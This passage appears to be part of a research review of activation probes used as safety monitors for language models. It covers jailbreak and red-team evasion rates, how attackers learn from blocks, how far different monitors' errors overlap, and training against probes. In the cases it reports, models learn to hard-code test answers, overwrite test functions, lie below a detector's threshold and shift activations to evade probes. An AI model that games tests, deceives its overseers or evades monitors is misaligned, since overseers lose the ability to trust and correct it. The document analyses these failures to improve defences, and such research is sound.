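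In 86.8% of 800 trials, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But the change was drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with weaker changes, about 20% of the traffic had to change before this method detected it reliably. On a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, harmful requests could increase a hundredfold, to 1% of traffic, and still be far below that level.

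The false alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong replaced the uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs a good sample of normal use to set a useful threshold.

A more basic limitation is that the alarm detects changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Going by the Gemini results, if users began to send very long inputs, the maximum-based probe would flag most of them, and an alarm based on its scores would go off almost at once. The mean probe would miss 99% of the long attacks, which is the more dangerous failure, but the alarm could stay silent because the probe would give those attacks the same low scores as harmless text.

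Only labelled cases can reveal misses of that kind. They are easy to get for a new model because the developer can rerun old test attacks and compare the results. New traffic is much harder to check. In the earlier example of a service with a million exchanges, the probe missed 10 harmful exchanges among the roughly 995,000 it did not flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the 10.

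## Whether users can write inputs that a live probe misses

Long inputs and model updates can cause a probe to miss things, and users who want a forbidden answer also deliberately search for inputs it misses. Their search is easier against a live probe than against one used only for audits, because they can see which attempts failed.

### What a user learns from a block

If a developer runs a probe only as a silent audit of stored conversations, a user who sends a harmful request gets the same reply whatever the score. The user learns nothing about the threshold, even from a thousand attempts. If the probe blocks replies, the user learns whether each input scored above the threshold. Each yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, and less if the user can guess it. For a user who is already 99% sure of a block, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. A good probe therefore reveals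 little per attempt, but users can easily make many attempts and share what they learn.

The operator learns from the same attempts. One blocked request may be a false alarm, but a long run of them from one account is hard to explain innocently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports breaking classifier defences of the kind that top AI companies use, and recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic. An audit could look for these patterns without revealing anything to the user, but it would let harmful replies through in the meantime.

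Users can learn less about a probe from a cascade than from a direct block. When the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ escalates an exchange, the user sees no sign of it unless the whole system then refuses. Based on the trial on production traffic, the system would refuse only about 1% of the exchanges that cross the probe's threshold.

Staying silent about a probe's results is less useful if attackers can test inputs elsewhere. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, point out that monitors are often openly available and give the same input the same score every time. An attacker with a copy can search offline for inputs it misses, without the provider seeing the failed attempts. A probe on a closed model is less exposed, because running a copy of the probe also requires the model's weights. Aremu and colleagues propose randomising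 the monitoring.

Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, see random decisions as a security risk. If a system has a 90% chance of blocking a request each time it is sent, someone who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. The two views are compatible if the operator makes the random choice once and keeps it secret, because resending a request then gives the same result.

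Kramár and colleagues also tested how much feedback helps an automated attacker. They gave a language model up to ten turns to get a harmful answer to each of 100 requests. After each turn, they told it whether it had passed the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. This worked less well than giving the same model ten independent attempts. Showing it successes and failures from other runs helped only negligibly.

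For this attacker, the number of attempts mattered more than the information from each one. The researchers raised the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26% by tuning its instructions. If every request were equally hard, ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others. A more capable attacker might learn more from its failures, so the experiment doesn't show that it is harmless to let attackers see when they are blocked.

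### Known jailbreaks and new ones in the Gemini study

The Gemini study included two tests of deliberate evasion. In the first, the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks to their short cyberattack requests, producing 17,108 test prompts. In the second, a language model rewrote the requests to get past safeguards, producing 431 prompts. An automated grader compared the replies with those of a Gemini model without safety training, so that a rewrite that had become harmless would not count as a success.

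| Classifier | Plain requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Linear probe, mean of token scores | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

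The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than of the plain requests they were based on. Apparently the disguise often made a request easier to detect, even though the probe's training data contained no jailbreaks. This fits the conclusion of *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) that adversarial intent leaves a stable signature in a model's activations. But the probe missed more than twice as many of the 431 red-team prompts as Flash did, a gap too large to be chance. If jailbreaks do leave a signature, the probe detected it much less reliably in these new prompts than in the known jailbreaks.

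The two linear probes apply the same kind of weights to the activations but combine token scores differently. Changing how the scores are combined cut the miss rate on known jailbreaks from 70.48% to 2.95%, so the activations did contain evidence of the jailbreaks. The moving-average probe also did best of these five on the red-team prompts, but it flagged three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

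The choice of threshold also affects how many attacks a probe misses. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight in choosing a threshold, the selected type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but its miss rate on the red-team prompts rose to 69.61%. An operator who adjusts the threshold to flag fewer ordinary prompts may therefore lose most of the probe's protection against determined attackers.

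Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite other researchers who think doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's test looks much more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers access to the protected model and offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions. The eight target questions were all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each reply against a list of key details, and a reply succeeded if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

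Over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one such vulnerability in the final system, and no attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The same programme had tested the three earlier designs:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version: separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
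| Small language model, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the previous version, the chance would be about 12%. These percentages are rough because they assume the attempts were independent, which they were not. The results are good evidence that adding the probe did not greatly weaken security, but only weak evidence that it improved security.

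The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also not conclusive evidence that none exists. Bounty hunters found none in the cascade of two language models either, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why both results can be true

Google's 42% miss rate can be consistent with Anthropic's one serious success in more than 1,700 hours of searching, because the two tests counted different things. Google measured how often a single prompt got past a single probe. Anthropic looked for one strategy that worked on most or all of eight questions. If a strategy got past a monitor 42% of the time on each question, independently, it would succeed on all eight only about 0.1% of the time.

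That cannot be the whole explanation. The 198,000 attempts were enough for nearly 25,000 sets of eight, and if 0.1% of those sets had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. The number would probably be higher, because a strategy that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. So Anthropic's complete system must have been harder to get past than Google's probe alone, at least for the attackers it faced.

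There are good reasons to expect this. Google's probe monitored only the prompt, while Anthropic's system also monitored the reply and could use a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks that are hard to recognise in a prompt become detectable once the model begins to respond. People attacking Anthropic's system also had to get a detailed answer, and evasion can make answers worse. Two attacks on the previous version of the system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively.

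How hard it is to evade safeguards also depends on the subject of the request. Harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble legitimate ones, and developers have put particular effort into protecting against biological weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested, taking about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort, since more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak.

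Anthropic's result is much less informative about a user who needs only one answer, because a strategy that works on a single question would not count as a high-risk vulnerability, however harmful the answer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes the same distinction for a later model. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones and that it suspected no one could currently achieve perfect resistance.

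The US government had just ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed that a reported jailbreak had prompted the order, and argued that a narrow jailbreak that exposed only minor, already known software flaws did not justify a recall. The dispute was about Fable's safeguards as a whole, not probes in particular, but it shows that a standard of "no universal jailbreak" may not satisfy everyone. Anthropic's own policy allows for some successful attacks, and the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks afterwards. This adds something like a silent audit to the live blocks.

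### Whether probes and text classifiers miss different inputs

If probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, an attacker has to find an input that gets past both. In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that the two made uncorrelated errors, and that activation monitors resisted adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, however much access the attacker had. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also says probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations.

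Probes have generally not held up well against inputs written to evade them. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed twice as many red-team prompts as Flash, which reads only text. Researchers have also shown that attackers can optimise inputs to lower a probe's score while the harmful behaviour persists, and *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats evasion through altered activations as a known failure mode of activation monitoring.

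The claim that probes and language-model classifiers make different errors has better support. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and Haiku classifier together stopped substantially more of the stored attacks than either did alone. But red-teamers had presumably aimed many of those attacks at the language-model classifiers then in use. If so, the probe would add less against people trying to get past both than it did in this test.

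*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a large overlap without any attacker. Karne had 647 harmful requests written at three levels of directness, with the same intent. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. In 86% of these cases, two graders agreed that at least one of its answers was harmful.

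Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The two activation probes missed 270 and 259 of the 344 requests, and four text classifiers missed between 153 and 321. The probes' AUROC on the indirect requests was still above 0.9, but this was misleading because the probes did much better on requests that the model would have refused anyway. The linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 21% of those it answered.

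Among Karne's seven monitors, 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. Karne attributes this overlap to a shared reliance on wording. As a request becomes less direct, the model's internal representation of harm weakens, which makes the model more likely to answer and lowers the score of a probe that reads that representation. A text classifier's own activations show the same weakness.

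This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because two monitors' errors can overlap more than chance predicts and still differ enough that using both helps. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If 5% get past both, that is five times what chance predicts, but still half as many as would get past either monitor alone.

The second monitor also adds false alarms, which can cancel much of its benefit. In Karne's test, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and the best single monitor missed only 116 requests when allowed the same false-alarm rate. When Karne held each pair's combined false-alarm rate to 1%, flagging a request whenever either monitor did so never beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores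 beat it for only one of the 21 pairs. Anthropic's comparison also held false alarms fixed, so the different outcomes probably reflect differences in the monitors and the attacks. For instance, Anthropic's probe read replies as well as requests, while Karne's monitors read only the requests.

Another reason to expect overlap is that activations may add little to what the text already shows. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original computations, and others used computations from a rerun with different wording, formatting or surrounding instructions. The original computations raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The gain was larger where paraphrasing the input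 changed what the model did, so activations may help most when behaviour depends on exact wording. But these results may not carry over to Karne's probes, which were meant to detect harm in the request rather than predict the model's behaviour.

Karne made one text classifier much less dependent on wording by training it on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of directness. It then caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests containing alarming words, up from 0.4%. Karne did not retrain the probes in this way. They may have less room to improve, because a probe has to work with the model's existing representation of a request, whereas training a text classifier can change how it represents the request.

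## Whether training against a probe changes the behaviour or only the score

When a developer trains a model against a probe and the score falls, the score alone can't show whether the model has stopped misbehaving. Researchers also need a measure of behaviour that does not depend on the probe, such as a hidden test of the code the model writes.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a low probe score can be misleading. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming tasks, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. The easiest way to cheat was to return the answer the visible test expected. The training objective penalised the score of a probe for this kind of cheating. In all three runs the score was almost zero from the first recorded step, yet by the end 95% to 97% of the model's programs passed the visible test and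 failed a hidden one.

The model had not learnt to evade the probe. Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations at the end of the program, where its AUROC was 0.775. But during training, the software read the probe after an added exchange that asked whether the model had responded truthfully. The score there was close to zero whatever the model had written, so the penalty had almost no effect.

The same study tested two monitors that estimate how early in its reasoning a model settles on its answer. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, but the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. A developer who looked only at the scores would have judged all six runs equally successful.

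### Frozen and updated probes in the same experiment

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* measures behaviour separately from the probe's score and compares frozen probes with updated ones. The researchers tested harmful requests on two models that would answer them: Mistral 7B, which had no safety training for such requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign replies from a public dataset. They tested honesty on Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers.

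At each step, the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scored every token of those replies. With a single probe, training then reduced

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

where z is the probe's score before the logistic function. The first term is a hinge penalty. It is 3 for a token with z = 2, 0.5 for a token with z = −0.5, and zero for any token at −1 or below, so training stops pushing a token once its score is safely low. The KL term limits how far the model drifts from the original on ordinary harmless exchanges. Its strength, β, was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

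The researchers tried single linear probes and sets of 16 non-linear probes. A set flags a token if any of its probes fires. Another language model graded the replies to 40 harmful requests, from 0 for no harmful help to 1 for the most useful harmful answer.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
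| Frozen set of 16 probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated set of 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models stayed harmful. This is partly because the hinge penalty applies to every reply, harmful or not. Suppose harmful replies have an average score of 1.5 and benign ones −1.5. If training shifts all activations so that every score drops by 2.5, the averages become −1 and −4. The penalty almost disappears, but the gap between the two groups is still 3, and the model's behaviour need not have changed. The activations did shift in this way in the experiments, with both groups moving together across the frozen probe's boundary until it no longer flagged harmful replies.

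Refitting the probe moves the boundary back between the two groups, and the penalty returns. Fitting a new probe after every update worked about as well as adjusting the old one, with harmfulness scores of 0.09 on Mistral and 0.10 on Llama for a linear probe. Refitting apparently works because it keeps the probe matched to the model's current activations. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same contrast, but its design is very similar to this study's and it may be an earlier version, so it adds little independent support.

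The gap between frozen and updated probes is large enough to trust, but the smaller differences in the table are not. The Llama model trained with an updated linear probe scored 0.22 the first time and 0.35 the second, on the same 40 requests.

The trained models remained reasonably useful. From each run, the researchers picked the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's average performance on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. This rule guarantees a good average but allows a larger loss on a single test. On Llama with 16 updated probes, mathematics rose from 0.50 to 0.56 while instruction-following fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Each test had only 100 questions, so either change could be due to chance.

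### What the models did instead of refusing

The trained models that the researchers picked explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken or nearly empty. One reply to a request for help with fake customer reviews only counted upwards from 1.

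This is a real change in behaviour, since a malicious user gets nothing useful from a fajita recipe, but it isn't the change a developer would have chosen. The penalty favours any reply that the probe scores as harmless, whether or not the model says it is declining. One model responded to a request about driving somebody to suicide by calling it a wonderful topic, then listed ways to support a person at risk. A grader looking for harmful instructions may score such a reply well, but no company would want to publish it.

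The honesty results look better. The MASK benchmark first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say otherwise. Qwen3-14B normally accepts that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when a user demanded an article proving it had not, the model invented a declassified memo and a whistleblower. After training with updated probes, it told the user that the animal was real. Its overall honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and its replies stayed coherent.

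These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 MASK prompts to pick the best version from each run and to report its score. The rise to 0.75 is too large for this to explain. The rise to 0.63 is less certain, since each score has a random error of about 0.05.

The harmlessness training was also easy to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model from the run with 16 updated probes on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning barely changed the score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which still had its refusal training, from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning overrides the small update the harmlessness training made to the model. Removing refusal directions affected the original model more, raising its score from 0.09 to 0.76, while the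 probe-trained model's score rose only from 0.13 to 0.17, presumably because that model hardly relied on refusing. A developer who customises models after safety training would have more reason to worry about the fine-tuning result.

### What a fresh probe can and cannot show

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fitted new linear probes to the trained models to test whether they could still be monitored. At the best layer, these probes separated harmful from benign text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For honesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The paper presents this as evidence against a categorical ban on training with interpretability tools.

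A high score from a fresh probe is good evidence that the training did not erase the information, but it doesn't show whether the operator's existing probe still works. On Llama, training with an updated linear probe made the model much safer, while training with a frozen one left the model harmful and the frozen probe unable to flag anything. A fresh linear probe reached 0.90 in both cases, so an operator who read only that figure could keep using a probe that no longer detects anything.

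The fresh probe also needs new labelled examples. Retraining worked for Duan after ordinary fine-tuning too, so its success here is weak evidence about whether training had favoured evasion.

The probe read the trained model's activations while the model processed replies from a public dataset in the main test, and replies written by the original model in a further test. A high AUROC therefore shows that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text that it didn't write. An auditor would want to know whether the model's activations reveal when it is writing something harmful itself. The two abilities may well go together, but these tests can't establish that they do.

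On MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty, a fresh probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training lowered the AUROC only slightly, but it was already low. A probe can apparently improve behaviour on a task where it would make a poor monitor.

Some of what survives may also be sensitivity to alarming words. In a recipe for a dessert called a "bomb", a fresh probe scored the word "bomb" highest, though its average score over the whole reply was low.

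In the study, the updated probes' weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but this does not show that the original direction had become useless, because many different directions can separate the same two groups. Wehner and Fritz found that even for the same unchanged model, probes trained on different samples of the same toxic comments had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. Finding out whether the old probe still works requires running it on the new model.

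### How accurate a detector has to be

The training objective in the comparison of frozen and updated probes did not reward harmful or dishonest answers. The case is harder when misbehaviour earns reward, as it did in Zhou and Tao's programming tasks. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) sets up such a case with 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, a company's assistant has information that the company's app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and a senior executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

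A linear lie detector, trained on 5% of the data, helped simulated reviewers choose between the replies. The reviewers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. A reward model learnt from their choices and then scored new replies during reinforcement learning. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without adapting to it earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

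The expected reward for lying is less than the 1 the model would get for telling the truth whenever t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. A detector that catches 60% of lies should therefore be more than enough to make honesty the better option, if the model doesn't adapt.

Before training with a lie detector, Llama 3.1 8B lied in about 22% of its replies. After training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, it lied in 93%, and almost all of those replies scored below the detector's threshold. After training with a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8%. The model switched from mostly deceptive to mostly honest at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

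A better detector lowers the average reward for lying and leaves fewer examples from which a model can learn to recognise undetected lies. In a variant with a stronger reward model, the reward model recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector caught around 60% of all lies, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%.

A probe used in training needs to stay accurate after the model adapts to it, and a test before training can't measure whether it will. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that learnt to cheat on programming problems by overwriting the function that tests its code. Nobody had prompted or trained it to cheat. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. The researchers ran each experiment ten times,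 and most runs with an ordinary probe penalty still ended in cheating.

They compared real monitors with imaginary ones that knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at random. A model can't learn to exploit random errors. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards work out as follows, if honest attempts solve 35% of the problems:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Average reward |
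|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 | 0.8 |
| Honest attempt | 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 | 1.25 |

Honesty earns more reward than cheating as long as the monitor catches at least 75% of cheating. A real monitor can start above that level and drop below it as the model learns to exploit its weaknesses. This fits the results of Wong and colleagues, in which simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. In a separate biography-writing task, a probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learnt to invent more.

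The same arithmetic explains why easier problems help. If honest attempts succeed half the time, their average reward rises to 1.70, and the monitor has to catch only 60% of the cheating for honesty to have the higher average reward. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest problem set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. This supports Nanda's earlier argument that evasion matters less when good behaviour is easy to learn.

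### Evasion through wording and through activations

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways training can lead a model to evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model produces text that the probe would have misjudged even before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations change, so the probe gives a lower score to text it used to flag. Running the same text through the original and trained models separates the two kinds of evasion. If a cheating program scores 0.9 on the original model's activations and 0.6 on the trained model's, the difference of −0.3 is representation drift.

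In the probe-penalty runs, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed only once cheating was already common. A developer who examined only the final model would have missed this order. Semantic evasion exploits blind spots the probe already had, but representation evasion changes the model's activations, so it may also affect other tools that read them.

The measure of drift comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, who built the coding environment that Zhou and Tao later adapted. In the original environment, too, the model can cheat by writing the expected answers into its program. *The Obfuscation Atlas* varied the strength of the detector penalty and the KL limit, and found outcomes ranging from honest programming to obfuscation. According to Zhou and Tao, cheating and probe evasion were common when the KL limit was weak (β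 = 0.0001), while honesty appeared when both the limit and the penalty were strong enough. But these settings do not fully determine the outcome. In Zhou and Tao's own runs, all with that weak KL limit, the same settings gave very different behaviour with different random seeds.

Drift in a deception probe's score has at least two possible explanations. A model that hard-codes the expected answers may still represent its program as deceptive, but in a form the probe misses. A fresh probe might then find the feature. Alternatively, the model may have stopped representing the program as deceptive. After hundreds of updates that reward hard-coding, it could come to treat the practice as a normal part of programming. A fresh probe would then have no representation of deception to detect, although it could still learn to recognise the cheating itself from labelled examples. This second kind of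 drift does not require training against a probe, since the reward for cheating could be enough to cause it.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a penalty in the reward can cause representation evasion. It shouldn't, if the earlier argument is right that a reward can't favour one way of representing a text over another. But Wong and colleagues found drift averaging −0.24 with an ordinary reward penalty, which they note is contrary to the Atlas. A possible explanation is that the argument covers only a single update. Over hundreds of updates, the changes that make low-scoring text more likely may also alter how the model represents it.

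A comparison with screening, which drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, suggests that the penalty was at least partly responsible for the probes' drift. With screening, the probes showed no drift, but models still learnt to cheat in ways the probes had missed from the start.

A probe can also lose accuracy while the model behaves well. The researchers trained one on programs from three earlier runs in which the model had cheated, and it suppressed cheating in new runs too. When they repeated those three runs, the probe's scores did not drift. In runs with new random seeds, which put the training problems in a different order, its scores drifted by −0.32, more than the ordinary probe's had. A developer could not have seen from the model's programs that the probe was becoming less reliable.

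Stronger penalties reduced cheating but increased drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the normal weight, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. With a weak penalty, the model cheated despite occasionally being penalised.

A moderately accurate detector can be enough if a KL limit keeps the model close to honest starting behaviour. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, Cundy and Gleave found that lying fell towards zero as they strengthened the limit. When they weakened it below half its usual value, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and at the weakest settings the lies became formulaic. The limit mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. They doubt that strong limits are practical for the most advanced models, because developers have been using increasingly weak ones when training models to reason.

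### How the probe's judgement reaches the model

Cundy and Gleave also trained models on the same comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. These models lied in less than 25% of their replies at realistic detection rates. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many new replies during training and can learn which lies go undetected, whereas DPO uses only the pairs it is given. DPO is therefore safer partly because it is a weaker training method, and a developer who needs reinforcement learning to teach difficult skills can't simply switch to it.

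Wehner and Fritz used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic. They had the original model write five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, then used the reply with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred example and the one with the highest as the rejected example. The scores came from a text classifier in one version and from probes in the others. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

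| Source of the scores | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, training with the text classifier damaged probes more than training with probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer low-scoring replies helps preserve the features that the probe reads. If so, keeping probes out of training does not guarantee that they will stay accurate. But Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone uses the table to rank methods.

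They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments while passing gradients through a frozen probe. The probe made little difference to the model's behaviour. Toxicity rose to 35% with it and 38% without it, and newly trained probes still reached 0.973. The frozen probe's scores all fell but kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of its accuracy. This closely resembles the frozen-probe result on Mistral and Llama, though it comes from a different research group and a much smaller model. When gradients pass through a frozen probe, shifting every score seems easier than changing the behaviour.

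Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not directly alter the activations the probes read. They report that their method cut false claims by Gemma-3-12B by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims without intervention. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into a reply as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the reply more careful, and 13 came from fixing or withdrawing individual claims. Both of these steps require a live probe to find the doubtful claims. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

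The ten-point improvement still seems to be real. The trained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, about 63, so it hadn't just become vaguer. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the trained model's activations or the original's. This test is more useful than fitting a fresh probe because it uses the probes that supplied the reward, although it covers only one training run. The main weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If Gemini makes consistent mistakes about facts, training against the probes could have led the model to make the same mistakes, and Gemini would have graded them as improvements.

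### Larger models

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and larger models could be either more or less likely to learn to evade a detector. In Cundy and Gleave's work, the lie detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, which should let it catch more lies at the same false positive rate. But larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might learn to evade a detector from the few lies it misses. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend when they trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters against detectors. All three became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

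Wong and colleagues found that more capable language-model judges stayed more accurate during training, even though all the judges had been about equally accurate beforehand. A probe reads the activations of the model in training, so it lacks the independence that a separate, larger judge can have. Even separate judges shared weaknesses. In three runs where training reduced one judge's accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who keeps a second monitor in reserve would need to check that it doesn't fail on the same outputs as the first.

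## Whether a probe can safely steer the model's activations

A developer can also act on a probe's score by changing the model's activations while it runs. If the score passes a threshold, the system shifts the activation before the next layer processes it. The weights stay the same and the reply continues, so the probe affects what the model writes next.

### Ways of moving an activation

The simplest kind of steering needs no probe. The system adds the same vector v to every activation at a chosen layer, on every input:

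h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength. To make a model refuse more, a developer might use the difference-in-means direction between refusals and compliant answers as v. But steering every input equally also makes the model refuse harmless requests. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on getting models to decline unanswerable questions about images, warns that this can introduce a "global refusal bias" and make the model less accurate on questions it could answer.

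*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method that steers the model only when it detects a harmful prompt. CAST compares the activation with a vector fitted to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the match passes a threshold, it adds a different vector, fitted to produce refusals. Because the vectors are separate, neither has to both predict harm and cause refusal. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) increases the steering strength with the evidence instead of switching it on or off, and reports less toxic text than CAST with a smaller loss of performance.

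*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses several probes at once. Each probe defines a boundary, and the activations on the safe side of every boundary form a region called a polytope. The system moves any activation outside this region to the nearest point in it and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if an activation has two entries and neither may exceed 1, then (3, 0.5) moves to (1, 0.5), and (3, 2) moves to (1, 1).

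### Why the probe cannot confirm its own correction

With a single linear probe, the nearest point has an exact formula. Suppose the probe's score is z = w·h + b and the developer wants it to be −m. The system computes

h′ = h − ((z + m) / ‖w‖²) w

The new score is w·h′ + b = z − (z + m) = −m.

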